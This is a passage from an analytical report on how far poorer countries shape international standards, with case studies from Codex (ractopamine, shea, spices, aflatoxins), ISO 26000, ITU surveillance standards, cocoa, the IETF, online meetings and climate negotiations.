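The ballot was secret, so nobody can say exactly how poorer countries voted, but several took public positions. The European Commission's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012) names India, Egypt, Kenya and Zimbabwe among the opponents. The Cattle Site's *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Residue Levels for Beef* (2012) names Ghana and the Philippines among the supporters. Accounts of Africa as a whole differ. The Council of the European Union's note *Ractopamine* (2012) refers to opposition from "many African and Asian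 countries", while Tips (2012), in *The Empire Shoves Ractopamine Down Our Throats after Razor-Thin Vote*, puts all of Africa in favour except Kenya, Egypt, Zimbabwe and Libya. Tips was in the room, but also led a group campaigning against the drug.

The vote totals suggest that most of the developing countries that voted probably supported the limits. The EU counted close to 45 European countries, including its own members, on its side. If all of them voted no, only about 22 of the 67 negative votes came from the rest of the world, while nearly all the 69 positive votes did. The limits would then have won about three quarters of the non-European vote, or about two thirds if ten of those European countries were absent or abstained. Too few rich countries are outside Europe to account for a majority of that size. It is unknown how the low-income and lower-middle-income countries split their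 votes.

Attendance could have decided the result. Two more opponents would have made the vote 69 to 69, and a tie would have left the limits unadopted. Global Farmer Network's *Ractopamine maximum residue standards approved by Codex* notes that about 50 of the roughly 185 members voted for neither side. The number of countries at the Commission's annual session also varies by far more than two. It fell from 144 in 2012 to 126 in 2013, according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Thirty-sixth Session Report* (2013).

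The Trust Fund was then paying for roughly 200 trips a year across all Codex meetings, and it very probably funded some of the delegates in Rome. Suppose it funded 20 of them, and 11 voted yes and nine voted no. Without them the result would have been 58 to 58, and the limits would have failed. If they had split ten to ten, the limits would have passed even without them. Since the ballot was secret, even a complete list of funded delegates would not show whether they changed the result.

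A defeat might only have delayed the limits, because members could have brought them back the next year. Members also could not use the vote to change the numerical limits. Ghana got the vote it asked for and the outcome it supported, but the adopted text was the draft that JECFA's work had produced, so the evidence of poorer countries' influence on content reaches only the second level, activity. Holding the chair also made little difference, since an Indian chaired the session that adopted the limits and India was among the opponents.

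### Lobbying, companies and large delegations

Both sides sought poorer countries' votes. Tips reports, citing unnamed sources, that the US ambassador in Rome spent the night before the final ballot telephoning delegates, and that somebody told Georgia and others to vote the American way "or else". He also says that the chair closed the debate with 36 delegations still waiting to speak.

African governments may have had their own reasons to support the limits. USTR's *Statement by Deputy US Trade Representative Siddiqui*, issued after the 2011 vote, pointed to countries that lack the resources to make their own scientific assessments. A ministry that depends on JECFA for nearly all its residue limits has an interest in protecting the panel's authority, even if it does not care about ractopamine. The statement came from the country that most wanted the limits, but the point is reasonable and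 could explain why Ghana insisted on following the procedure.

Rich countries can also send many more people. The American delegation in 2012 had 24 members: two co-delegates, the national Codex manager, 13 government advisers and eight advisers from outside government. The session had 580 representatives from 144 countries and 36 organisations, an average of about three each. A delegation of three can barely cover the main debate, let alone negotiate informally and consult its government at the same time.

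Companies take part as advisers on national delegations and through observer organisations, which may speak but not vote. The mediation group on ractopamine had two observers, one from the animal medicines industry and one from Consumers International, a federation of consumer groups. Their resources were unequal, since an industry body can draw on its members' laboratories and test results. The peanut case shows how useful technical criticism of a dataset can be to an organisation without a vote.

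Some later votes were less close. In 2023 the Commission adopted limits for zilpaterol, another growth promoter, by 88 votes to 49 with 11 abstentions, according to Food Safety News' *Codex adopts standards on E. coli, remote audits and growth promoter* (2023). Opponents would have needed 39 more votes for a tie, far more than a travel fund could plausibly have supplied. Leprêtre (2022), a food safety specialist at the law firm Keller and Heckman, reported that a year earlier, under a special procedure requiring a two-thirds majority, the same limits fell three votes short of moving to the final step. Because extra votes would also have raised the threshold, moving the limits forward would have taken about nine more delegates in favour, or three opponents changing sides. Zimbabwe opposed ractopamine but supported zilpaterol, so a country's vote on one drug does not reliably predict its vote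 on another.

### Shea butter and spices

Poorer countries have found it easier to influence standards for products they grow themselves. The 2017 African regional standard for unrefined shea butter covers a product that African countries know better than anyone else, and only members from the region could vote on it. It created requirements where there had been none, which puts it at the fourth level. Any help from participation funding probably came from the first Trust Fund's travel grants.

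A regional standard has limited reach, however, because much of the shea trade is with buyers outside Africa, who have less reason to follow it. Nigeria is now leading a group that proposes to add shea to the worldwide standard for named vegetable oils, with Ghana, India and the Netherlands as co-hosts. Codex Alimentarius' *Revision to the Standard for Named Vegetable Oils* gives October 2027 as the deadline for comments. Three of these four countries are lower-middle-income, an unusually high share for the leadership of a worldwide Codex text. So far this is evidence of office, the third level. A disagreement between a European buyer and a Nigerian producer, for example over the permitted acidity, would test whether that office brings real influence.

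India took a more expensive route with spices. At the 2012 session, it proposed a new Codex committee to write standards for a wide range of them. The Commission was receptive, though the United States and others wanted a clearer scope, and India agreed to prepare a discussion paper. India now hosts the committee at its own expense. It is a lower-middle-income country, but it has a large spice industry and enough money to run an international committee. Its influence on spice standards comes more from its own spending than from participation funding.

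Smaller countries have benefited from India's investment. The large cardamom standard, which Bhutan, India and Nepal drafted after their joint Trust Fund project, is the Codex text that participation funding most plausibly helped to bring about. It reaches the fourth level, and would come closer to the fifth if there were evidence that Bhutan and Nepal had secured particular requirements that India would have left out.

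Hosting the committee has not given producers everything they wanted. Countries that grow saffron, which is very expensive and often counterfeited, wanted labels to state the country of harvest as well as the country of origin. The committee left the country of harvest voluntary, and Leprêtre describes a division between members who wanted to protect traditional production and those who favoured other methods and larger volumes. The most important safety limits are also set elsewhere, and a favourable definition of cinnamon does not help an exporter whose cinnamon exceeds the lead limit. Leprêtre reports that in 2025 the contaminants committee, which the Netherlands hosts, approved maximum lead levels of 2.5 mg/kg in dried bark spices and 2.0 mg/kg in dried culinary herbs. Brazil had chaired earlier drafting on lead in spices.

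These cases fit the idea that poorer countries succeed more easily where rich countries have little at stake. Shea and cardamom met no opposition comparable to the EU's resistance on cadmium, which delayed agreement for years. A 2012 decision on date paste also fits this idea. The United States preferred a worldwide standard because the product is traded internationally, but it did not oppose the Near Eastern countries' request for a regional one, and the request succeeded. At the same session, the Commission stopped work on a standard for processed cheese, which is a large industry in rich countries. Some members had wanted the standard to help trade, while the United States and others argued that the product varied too much to standardise.

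Selection could partly explain the pattern. Governments with small budgets are likely to propose work they expect to succeed, so few of their initiatives will threaten a major industry. Product standards also require different evidence from contaminant limits. Defining shea butter mostly requires knowledge of how people make it, whereas setting a limit for cadmium requires hundreds of measurements. Poorer countries may do better with shea because they have the relevant knowledge, and might do so even if European companies cared a great deal about the result.

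### Aflatoxins in food for infants

In November 2022 the Commission adopted aflatoxin limits for infants' cereal-based food, although nearly 50 members recorded reservations. Food Safety News named Algeria, Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Morocco, Senegal, Tunisia, Uganda and Zimbabwe among the objectors. Aflatoxins can contaminate maize and other staples, so the limits mattered to many of these countries.

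Above all, they objected that the text set a higher maximum level for food aid than for food on general sale. Leprêtre writes that almost all African countries expressed strong discontent. To a health minister in Ethiopia, it could easily look as though Codex considered a more contaminated product good enough for poor children. The argument for the higher limit was that a stricter one might leave relief agencies unable to buy enough food at an affordable price. JECFA's secretariat said that both levels protected health. If that is right, the objectors might have been worse off had they won, even though winning would have shown that they had influence.

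The EU, the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Singapore also had reservations, so the defeat was not simply a contest between rich and poor. Rich countries had not controlled the drafting either. Codex Alimentarius' *Maximum levels for total aflatoxins in certain cereals and cereal-based products* records that Brazil led the working group and India co-chaired it. The objectors were numerous and had powerful allies, but they were contesting a technical judgement at the final meeting, 16 months after FAO's *Aflatoxin in cereals and cereal-based products* (2021) called for measurements. To argue for a single lower limit, they would have needed figures showing that relief agencies could still find enough food that met it.

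The countries that objected to the aflatoxin limits could also have asked for a vote, as Ghana had done over ractopamine. The Commission voted on zilpaterol at the same session but adopted the aflatoxin limits without a vote. A reservation records a country's disagreement without changing the text, so this case reaches only the second level.

Two of the objectors, Ghana and Senegal, had been among the first recipients of support from the second Trust Fund. The support may have helped them prepare a position, though they might have objected without it. Either way, the limit for food aid did not change.

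## Case studies at ISO and ITU

Most of the African governments that objected to the aflatoxin limits joined the debate after others had drafted them. ISO tried to avoid that problem with ISO 26000, a standard published in 2010 that advises organisations on social responsibility, including human rights, labour practices, the environment and consumer protection. ISO gave developing countries half of the leading posts, and a trust fund paid for some of the delegates to attend.

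### Half of the leading posts

ISO (2004) gave leadership of the working group jointly to the standards bodies of Brazil and Sweden, when 110 of its 146 members were developing countries. Brazil supplied the chair, Jorge Cajazeira of the paper company Suzano, and Sweden supplied the vice-chair. The working group then paired an expert from a developing country with one from a developed country in each of the remaining leadership posts. Both partners held office from the start, whereas in ordinary twinning one partner trains the other.

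The group also balanced the interests its members represented. Each national body could nominate up to six experts, and ISO asked it to find one each from industry, government, labour, consumer groups, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and a mixed category of researchers, consultants and others. Each international organisation could nominate two.

*Private Standardization in Public International Lawmaking* (Diller, 2012) describes how the trust fund worked. Diller was a lawyer at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, but wrote in a personal capacity. The donors included the governments of Finland and the Netherlands, the Swedish and Norwegian aid agencies, and companies such as Sony, Petrobras and Novo Nordisk. The fund gave priority to under-represented interests and regions, but it could also support people from rich countries. Suzano, the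 chair's employer, was also a donor, so it helped to pay for delegates whose objections the chair might have to judge.

The rules on those objections were more favorable to developing countries than ISO's usual ones. As in other ISO projects, the chair decided whether opposition came from an important part of the interests concerned. Under the ISO 26000 procedures, however, the chair also had to consider how developed and developing countries and the stakeholder groups were represented among the objectors. The chair therefore had more reason to heed an objection from several African delegations than the chair of an ordinary ISO committee would have had.

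Pairing determined how many posts developing countries held, but not who filled them. ISO's management board appointed the chairs, and Diller found no transparency in how the leadership reviewed nominations for the posts just below chair.

### Who attended and who spoke

According to ISO (2005), 225 experts from 43 member countries, 21 of them developing, came to the first meeting in Salvador, Brazil. By February 2010, ISO (2010) counted 436 experts and 195 observers from 94 countries. ExpokNews' *How developing countries contributed to ISO 26000*, a reposted ISO article, reports that the number of experts from developing countries rose from 105 in September 2005 to 221 in May 2009.

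The number of experts from developing countries roughly doubled, from 105 to 221, but the whole group also nearly doubled, from 225 in 2005 to 436 in 2010, so the increase cannot simply be credited to the trust fund. Developing countries' share was about 47 per cent at the start and 51 per cent near the end. These shares are rough because the dates do not match exactly, and ISO (2013) later put the figure at just over 40 per cent. Developing countries already had a large share of the experts by 2005, and the fund's rules date from 2006. The money may still have kept people coming who would otherwise have dropped out. But *Power and Institutions in Global Standardization* (Bres and Raufflet, 2011), which draws on interviews with participants and observation of a week-long meeting in Quebec, reports that most participants paid their own costs.

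Attending meetings did not ensure that experts from developing countries were heard. SOMO's *The ISO Working Group on Social Responsibility* (2007), a briefing from a Dutch organisation that studies multinational companies, reports that these experts outnumbered the others by early 2007 but often were not heard enough in plenary meetings, because the group worked only in English and moved quickly. SOMO thought that people from English-speaking countries, former British colonies and Scandinavia had the advantage. This would have helped a Ghanaian more than a Senegalese, whatever their countries' incomes. SOMO was urging NGOs to join the process at the time, so it had little reason to exaggerate its faults.

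The organisers held a session of a day or two for delegates from developing countries before each plenary, and a contact group collected these delegates' shared concerns. Task forces translated important documents into French, Spanish, Arabic, Russian and German, though delegates from countries such as Senegal still had to argue in English.

Much of the drafting moved to a smaller team in November 2007. A South African consultant, Jonathon Hanks, chaired it, and each of the six stakeholder groups supplied one member from a developed country and one from a developing country (ISO 2008). These seats probably gave developing countries more influence than their numbers in plenary did, because the team decided what to do with comments on the drafts. One draft had attracted about 5,200 comments, too many to debate in plenary, so the team had wide discretion. Diller reports frequent complaints that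 it did not make clear why it accepted some comments and not others.

Each national body was supposed to have a committee at home representing all six interests. In a survey answered by 43 experts in 33 countries, half of those from developing countries said that all six were taking part at home, compared with 76 per cent of those from developed countries. The sample is small, and only one labour expert replied. But an international employers' federation also complained that national bodies had often chosen experts while barely consulting, or not consulting at all, the groups they were meant to represent. Delegates chosen this way may add to a developing country's numbers while representing only their own views.

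### Whose comments the drafters accepted

ISO made the comments public for the first time, so researchers could compare requests with results. Balzarova and Castka (2012), in *Stakeholders' Influence and Contribution to Social Standards Development*, checked all 2,052 comments on one working draft against the next draft. They coded a comment as accepted if the new text adopted most of what was requested, as rejected if it adopted little or none, and as neutral if the result was mixed or no change was requested.

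| Source of comments | Comments | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 683 | 186 | 27% |
| NGOs | 264 | 65 | 25% |
| Consumers | 250 | 74 | 30% |
| Researchers, consultants and others | 236 | 69 | 29% |
| Government | 201 | 47 | 23% |
| Labour | 89 | 25 | 28% |
| Joint comments, including those from national committees | 429 | 94 | 22% |

The total is 2,152 because some comments had more than one sponsor. The acceptance rates hardly differ, and Balzarova and Castka conclude that industry had the most influence simply because it sent the most comments. Industry won 186 changes and labour 25, although labour had a slightly higher acceptance rate.

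A fair procedure can therefore produce very unequal results. If a rich country sends 200 comments and a poor one sends ten, and the drafters accept a quarter of each, the rich country gets 50 changes and the poor one gets two or three. Paying for the poor country's delegate to attend doesn't change this unless someone also has time to read the draft and write comments. The count gives large and small changes equal weight, and more than half of the comments were neutral.

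Groups had more influence on subjects they knew. Drafters accepted most of the consumer groups' advice on the consumer chapter and rejected more of the advice from others. African countries similarly had an advantage in defining shea butter. The drafters rejected most requests to reopen the agreed format of the standard, including consumer groups' calls for certification. Anyone who joined after the outline was settled in September 2005 had missed the chance to change it.

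Balzarova and Castka's method measures requested changes, the fourth level of evidence, and would work as well for countries as for stakeholder groups. Sorting the comments by each country's income group and by whether the trust fund had paid for its experts would test the fund better than any of the attendance figures.

### Which passages changed

ExpokNews' article says developing countries had "significant influence" on the content of ISO 26000 but gives no example. Its author appears to be Perla Puterman, who had moderated the contact group for developing countries and so would have been describing her own work. Ward (2011), in *The ISO 26000 International Guidance Standard on Social Responsibility*, is more specific. Ward represented a research institute on environment and development, attended six of the eight plenary meetings, and admits to not being neutral.

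Developing countries may have helped decide whether the standard would exist. At a conference in 2004, before there was a trust fund or a working group, some of their delegates made a statement supporting the project. Ward, citing an interview with a member of ISO's advisory group, describes the statement as apparently critical to the consensus for going ahead.

The clearest change to the text came near the end. The draft that went to ballot in 2009–10 told organisations not to discriminate on grounds of sexual orientation. Many national delegations objected, in identical words, that this conflicted with religion, national law and local culture. Eighteen of the 78 votes were against the draft, including those of Bahrain, Iran, Kuwait, Libya, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. If two more of the 78 had voted against it, the negative share would have exceeded the limit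 of a quarter and forced another draft. At the last plenary, in Copenhagen, the group replaced "sexual orientation" with "personal relationships". Six of the eight countries then voted for the standard, while Iran abstained and Libya did not vote.

This is good evidence of a requested change, but the six that switched were all high-income countries, which did not need a trust fund to cover their travel. It also shows that a delegation can succeed without serving its people's interests. Same-sex relations were illegal in more than seventy countries, and gay employees there lost an explicit mention that they might have used in a dispute with a multinational employer.

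China's delegation held that national law must always prevail over international norms, and later asked for a principle of "respect for difference" that would rank above those norms. The group refused, but added a sentence advising organisations to consider legal, cultural, political and other diversity "while being consistent with international norms of behaviour". Ward thinks this may have been critical to China's vote in favour. The World Bank still classed China as lower-middle-income in 2010, so by that measure a poorer country had changed the text. However, the consent of few other poorer countries would have mattered as much.

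China and India had powerful allies on trade. The two countries feared that importing countries would use the standard to justify barriers against their goods. The United States and Canada wanted wording to stop governments relying on ISO 26000 in WTO disputes, partly with European restrictions on genetically modified products in mind. Austria and Sweden at first opposed any such wording, but by 2009 it was clear that there would be no consensus without it, and the group included it. Because the United States and Canada had led the campaign, it is hard to say what India and China added. India also wanted to delete an annex listing other social responsibility schemes, and appealed to ISO's management board when the chair would not allow a discussion. The annex stayed, and India voted against the standard, as did the United States, Cuba, Turkey and Luxembourg.

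Two less dramatic passages probably mattered more to low-income countries. One advises organisations to consider how their purchasing decisions affect others and to promote fair sharing of the costs of responsible practices along the supply chain. This addresses a common fear among experts from developing countries that buyers would demand better conduct and leave small suppliers to pay for it. The other concerns businesses that operate informally, without registering or paying tax, as many do in poor countries. Development specialists generally favour partnerships between large companies and these businesses, but the group put respect for the law first and allowed only narrow exceptions. A company following the guidance therefore has a reason to avoid the informal suppliers that most need its custom.

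Some of the most effective participants relied on an institution's authority rather than on numbers. In an agreement with ISO, the ILO secured a promise that the standard would be consistent with international labour standards, and the right to have its comments sent to every ISO member before the final vote. John Ruggie, the UN's special representative on business and human rights, was not in the working group, but in November 2009 he sent it a note asking for changes to bring the draft into line with his UN framework. The drafting team accepted his criticism. Atler (2011), a Swedish NGO expert on that team, credits the UN framework with decisive help on the human rights text. Poorer countries could also make submissions through a regional body or a UN agency, which may achieve more than sending one more delegate to a meeting of 400 people, provided that the body or agency agrees with them.

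### Guidance that nobody can certify

Sceptics can object that this agreement was possible because the stakes were so low. ISO 26000 uses "should" throughout instead of "shall", and states that it is "not intended or appropriate for certification purposes or regulatory or contractual use". Losing an argument over such a text harms a country much less than having its chocolate exceed a cadmium limit.

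Bres and Raufflet, whose interviews support part of this, argue that ISO kept powerful opponents involved by giving up certification early, which made the process look to those opponents like a forum for discussion. ISO presented the same process to NGOs and other outsiders as a place where they could make real rules, citing the paired posts and its many developing-country members as evidence. On this account, the organisations with most to lose tolerated sharing power because ISO had already limited that power.

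The vague wording also helped, because both sides could accept "personal relationships" and read it in their own way. Delegates can't agree on a pass mark like this. They can settle on a number between the two proposed, as they did over cadmium in chocolate, but each side can then work out how much of its trade will fail.

Still, governments were wary of the text. They argued over it for five years, spent much of that time on trade law, and nearly rejected it. They had some reason for concern, because guidance can later become a requirement. According to Bres and Raufflet, standards bodies in Brazil and Portugal had started to develop certifiable versions by 2010, and Austria and Denmark were expected to follow. A supplier in Kenya might eventually have to meet one of these to keep a European customer. The paired posts and the trust fund applied only to the international text, so Kenya would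 have had no comparable role in writing the requirements its suppliers could fail.

ISO 26000 therefore shows that leadership posts can be shared in a very large group, and that countries that don't usually shape standards can get wording changed. It is much weaker evidence about measurable requirements, where a committee needs test data and the outcome usually costs someone money.

### Surveillance standards at ITU

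At ITU, companies from China, a developing country, drafted standards that other countries were expected to use. In December 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese companies including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video monitoring. African governments often turn ITU standards into national policy because they lack the resources to write their own, and several were already buying Chinese surveillance equipment. Critics feared that the companies selling this equipment were also writing the rules for the governments buying it.

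These drafts would increase any count of contributions from developing countries without representing Zambia. The number of proposals is an unreliable measure even of China's influence, because the Chinese state has offered companies tax credits or subsidies based on how many they submit, according to the United States Studies Centre.

An African government that disliked a draft ITU standard on facial recognition could argue that the technology has policy implications, and it would not need a laboratory to do so. If other members agreed, the draft would go through ITU's slower approval route, where a single government can block it.

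Defenders of the proposals can reasonably argue that ITU standards are voluntary, that any member can submit a rival text, and that somebody has to write the first draft. A common interface between cameras and software could also free a city from relying on one supplier, which would help a poor buyer more than a rich one. Their case is much less convincing for a text that lists what a surveillance system should be able to do. An official who copies such a list into a tender also copies the supplier's idea of what the police need, and competitors without those features drop out.

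The buyers' interests also vary. An interior ministry that has already bought Chinese cameras may sincerely want the standard to match them, while people who attend protests in the same city may want no such standard. Support for the draft from the ministry's delegate counts as activity, the second level, but it is equally consistent with a considered national position and with a favour to a supplier.

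Many facial recognition systems of that period misidentified African faces more often than European ones. An African delegation could have shown its independence by asking for a maximum error rate, measured on faces from the country buying the system. This requirement would protect people from wrongful arrest and might disqualify some of the products on sale. To defend a particular figure, the delegation would need a test set of local faces, collected with consent, and engineers to run the trials. A fellowship that covers the flight to Geneva does not fund the test set or the engineers.

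### Cocoa at ISO

ISO's 2019 series on sustainable and traceable cocoa, ISO 34101, differs from both of these cases because the producing countries had a lot of money at stake and the text contains requirements that an auditor can check. Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, both lower-middle-income countries, grow more than half of the world's cocoa. A rule on tracing beans back to the farm means keeping records for hundreds of thousands of smallholders, so the two governments had good reason to care who would pay for them.

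In 2021 the two countries followed it with an African regional standard for sustainable cocoa, ARS 1000. They may have been dissatisfied with the ISO series, or they may have wanted a version they could enforce through their own cocoa boards. Comparing the two texts clause by clause would help to tell which, since any requirement that appears only in the African standard may be something the producers wanted and did not get at ISO. They had the bargaining power to write their own standard because chocolate makers cannot easily buy that much cocoa anywhere else.

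## Comparisons where travel cost little or the money came from home

A travel fund could not have given Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire their bargaining power over cocoa. Other settings test the effect of travel money more directly. If fares and hotels are the main barrier for poorer countries, their influence should rise sharply wherever people can take part from home. If the larger obstacles are a shortage of engineers, companies and paid working time, free access should add participants without changing much of the text. Countries that paid their own way also show what a country has to pay for besides travel.

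### A standards body that works by email

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), founded in 1986, writes many of the technical rules computers follow to exchange data over the internet. It has no membership fees and no national delegations. Anyone can post a proposal, called an Internet-Draft. If a working group adopts the draft, participants debate it on a public mailing list and revise it, often many times, before it appears in the document series known as RFCs. According to the World Bank, the IETF makes decisions by email to save on travel time and costs. It holds three large meetings a year, but BTW Media's *IETF attendance fees and the price of a voice* explains that decisions made there remain accountable to the mailing list, and that every meeting must offer a free way to join remotely.

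Few standards bodies would cost an engineer in Malawi less to join than the IETF. Yet the World Bank reports that 80 per cent of the 7,831 people who took part in 2024 were from Europe and North America. That percentage is uncertain because it comes from a voluntary survey, not from the participant count. The survey went to about 53,000 addresses and received some 1,400 replies (IETF 2025). Still, the two regions' combined share changed little between the IETF's snapshots for 2023 and 2025, from 79.4 to 76.5 per cent, while Africa's rose from 2.0 to 3.2 per cent.

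Authorship is a better sign of influence than mailing-list membership. The table compares the 2025 survey with two counts of authors, one from the IETF's *Internet-Draft and RFC statistics* and the other from *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2021).

| Region | Survey respondents, 2025 | Authors of Internet-Drafts (undated count) | Authors of RFCs, 2020 |
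|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 35.9% | 32.5% | 44% |
| Europe | 40.6% | 29.3% | 40% |
| Asia | 11.2% | 37.4% | 14% |
| Africa | 3.2% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Latin America (South America only for authors) | 3.1% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

The columns cover different people and periods, and many authors gave no location, so small differences mean little. But Africa's share of authors is about a sixth of its share of respondents. The draft statistics list 16 authors in Africa out of roughly 2,900. *Mapping the Gap*, a presentation by Mohamed, a doctoral student in Madagascar, puts the proportion of RFCs with an African co-author at 0.24 per cent, or a little over 20 of about 9,000.

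Asia had the same free access as Africa and did much better. McQuistin and colleagues found that Asia's share of RFC authors rose from 6 per cent in 2001 to 14 per cent in 2020, while North America's fell from 75 to 44 per cent. Much of the difference is probably due to who employs the authors. The Chinese equipment maker Huawei first appeared among authors' employers in 2005, and by 2018 it employed nearly one author in ten. In its latest survey, IETF (2026) found that 64 per cent of respondents worked for companies, slightly more than the 57 per cent of high-income countries' delegates at ISO who did.

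Employers matter because the work takes so much time. Regular participants spent a median of nine hours a week on the IETF in 2024 and six in 2025. Nine hours a week adds up to nearly 12 full working weeks a year, while attending all three meetings takes about three weeks. A travel grant would pay for the three weeks away and leave most of the work unpaid. In both surveys, respondents rated the time needed to read emails and documents as the biggest obstacle to taking part.

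The 2024 survey also suggests that people need 15 to 20 years before they feel they understand the IETF's processes well. The figure comes from comparing newcomers with veterans at a single date, so it may exaggerate how much people learn by staying, because anyone who gave up in confusion after three years is missing from the veterans. Long service is nevertheless common among document authors. McQuistin and colleagues found that 35 per cent had taken part for more than 15 years.

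Documents are also taking longer to finish. The median time from first draft to publication rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 days in 2020. At three meetings a year, a draft now passes through nine or ten, so a fellowship that covers one meeting lets its holder attend only a small part of the discussion.

The IETF is an imperfect test because travel still helps there. More than half of the registrations for its 2025 meetings were for in-person attendance, and Mohamed lists fares and visas among the barriers for Africans. Language is another barrier, since all deliberations are in English, mostly American English, according to Research ICT Africa's *Mapping African digital infrastructures part 3* (2022). Some African engineers may also see no reason to join, since few companies on the continent make the equipment that the standards govern. The regional figures also group Japan with Bangladesh,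 so they cannot show how poorer countries as a class have fared. Still, if fares were the main obstacle, a body that lets anyone write and object by email should have far more African authors than it does.

### When the meetings moved online

When the pandemic moved many Codex, ISO and ITU meetings online from 2020, the cost of attending fell for every country at once, whether or not its government was keen to take part. This change therefore provides a test without the self-selection that affects travel grants. A proper test would count speeches and written comments by income group before, during and after the online period.

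The headline figures cover attendance only, and they don't separate low-income countries such as Burundi from middle-income ones such as Brazil. Delegates from a record 85 countries joined the Codex committee on food additives in September 2021, according to Keller and Heckman's *Gone virtual and nevertheless been successful!* (2021). Codex Alimentarius (2021) reported that more than 600 people regularly attended the Commission's session that November, compared with 580 representatives at the 2012 session in Rome. Connections to ITU's electronic meetings peaked higher in 2021 than in 2023.

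For ISO, the World Bank's survey groups countries by income but covers only 2024, so earlier years can't be compared. Committees had begun to allow virtual participation by then, but the typical standards body in a low-income country still sent one delegate to plenary meetings. The survey's count may omit people who joined online.

Accounts of online Codex meetings are mixed. Kimutai Maritim of Kenya, who chaired the African region's first informal online meeting, called the format cost-effective and wanted other committees to try it. *COVID-19 / Codex Africa region holds first informal meeting online*, the Codex Alimentarius article that reports his comments, also says that poor internet connections made such meetings difficult for some countries. In *Top tips for intervening in virtual meetings*, Massey (2020), a Codex official, complained of speeches that were "too long, too vague, too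 rambling" and said that organisers were shortening agendas.

Informal bargaining continued online. After the spice committee's first online session, the Nigerian delegate Babajide Jamodu credited agreement on cloves and ginger to electronic drafting groups and to informal contacts before and during the meeting (Codex Alimentarius, *First virtual session sees new Codex spices standards ready for adoption*, 2021). The Commission also settled the cadmium limits for chocolate online in 2021, but this followed many years of preparation, so little of the agreement can be attributed to the online format.

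Better evidence comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Governments approve the summaries of its reports line by line, and for its sixth assessment they had to do so online. *Government Participation in Virtual Negotiations* (Bayer, Crippa and colleagues, 2024) found that governments registered larger delegations after the move online but did not necessarily speak more often. Time differences significantly reduced engagement, particularly for countries in the Pacific.

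Those findings apply unevenly to poorer countries. A meeting that opens at 1 p.m. in Geneva in January opens at 3 p.m. in Nairobi and at midnight in Fiji. Most low-income countries are in Africa, within a few hours of Geneva time, so time zones are a poor explanation for their delegates' silence. Bad connections and competing office duties are more likely explanations. A delegate who joins from her desk may have to answer her minister's calls and do other work that she would leave behind if she flew to Geneva.

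The IPCC's scientists had faced similar problems in 2020, when one working group had a month to move an authors' meeting online. The organisers scaled back the agenda and scheduled the main events with participants' time zones in mind (IPCC, 2020). Even so, GPB, a public broadcaster in the US state of Georgia, reported that almost a third of all participants, and 36 per cent of those from developing countries, said they could not take part fully. The small gap suggests that the format hampered people from rich countries nearly as much. For *Influencing Outcomes in a Changing Environment at the WTO*, Pigman (2021) interviewed officials and diplomats about online trade talks and found that least developed and small states had difficulty with the design of negotiations as well as with the technology.

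There is also evidence that being present matters. Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China* describes a session that overran by more than 30 hours. Many small delegations, especially from small island states and least developed countries, could not stay, and the others took the final decisions without them. Money for two more hotel nights and a flexible ticket might have let some of them take part in those decisions. A chair who refused to take decisions after the scheduled close might have done the same, at no cost to donors.

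The online period was an imperfect experiment. The pandemic strained the health and agriculture ministries that handle Codex work, and may have kept their officials from commenting. Committees also postponed sessions and cut agendas, so a fall in speeches could mean there was less to discuss. If chairs put off the most contentious items, delegates also had fewer reasons to object. A flat count of speeches therefore does not prove that travel costs had never mattered, though it makes it less likely that these costs had kept away many delegates who wanted to speak.

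### What climate negotiations add

Researchers have studied climate talks more closely than standards committees. *Determinants of bargaining success in the climate change negotiations* used delegate interviews and coded statements to establish what each country wanted on eight issues, such as targets for cutting emissions. It then measured how far the state of the negotiations was from each country's original position, giving more weight to the issues that mattered most to that country. Powerful countries, measured by total GDP, and countries highly vulnerable to climate change did better, while those with extreme positions did worse.

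The result for vulnerability is encouraging for poorer countries because it suggests that a strong case can partly make up for a small economy. But a country can score well on this measure through luck as well as influence. Suppose five countries want cuts of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent, and they agree on 30. The country that wanted 30 gets a perfect score even if its delegates never spoke, while the one that wanted 50 scores badly even if its pressure raised the figure from 20. Countries with extreme positions will therefore tend to look unsuccessful, whatever their effect on the bargaining.

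Donors can change the size of a country's delegation more easily than its GDP. Klöck, Baatz and Wendler (2025), in *Procedural justice and (in)equitable participation in climate negotiation*, argue that a country needs about 15 delegates to take part fairly in United Nations climate talks, and show that many send fewer. They recommend giving poor states more money for delegates or trimming the agenda so that smaller teams can follow it. They base the threshold on principles of fairness and compare it with data on delegation size, so their argument does not depend on an estimate of how much a fifteenth delegate changes the text.

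Such an estimate would be hard to make because countries that send many delegates also differ in other ways. *Which Countries Send More Delegates To Climate Change Conferences?* (2020) found that delegation size at the annual conferences from 1995 to 2015 depended on a country's resources and interests. A simple correlation between large delegations and good results would therefore also reflect wealth and motivation. *Delegation size and equity in climate negotiations* reports that delegations from low-income and lower-middle-income countries, mostly in sub-Saharan Africa, have grown considerably compared with those of other groups. It says this growth may make the negotiations fairer, but that size is only one factor in success. A follow-up comparing those countries' requests with the adopted decisions, before and after the growth, would be much more useful to a donor than another count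 of delegates.

Climate talks are also an imperfect guide to technical standards because governments there can bargain across subjects, such as by trading support on finance for a concession on reporting. A country that objects to a test method in a standard usually has less to trade, and it is more likely to need laboratory evidence to support its objection.

### China and South Korea

China joined ISO in 1978 and has expanded its role there mostly at its own expense. It was a participating member of 465 ISO committees and subcommittees about two decades ago and of 763, nearly all of them, in 2024, according to the United States Studies Centre. Its secretariats and working group convenorships together rose from 21 in 1998 to 373 in 2023.

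Other Asian countries rose too. *Participation in ISO*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, counts only secretariats. Between 2000 and 2021, China went from six to 68, South Korea from none to 20, and Japan from 35 to 81. China had held 79 in 2019 but lost 13 within a year.

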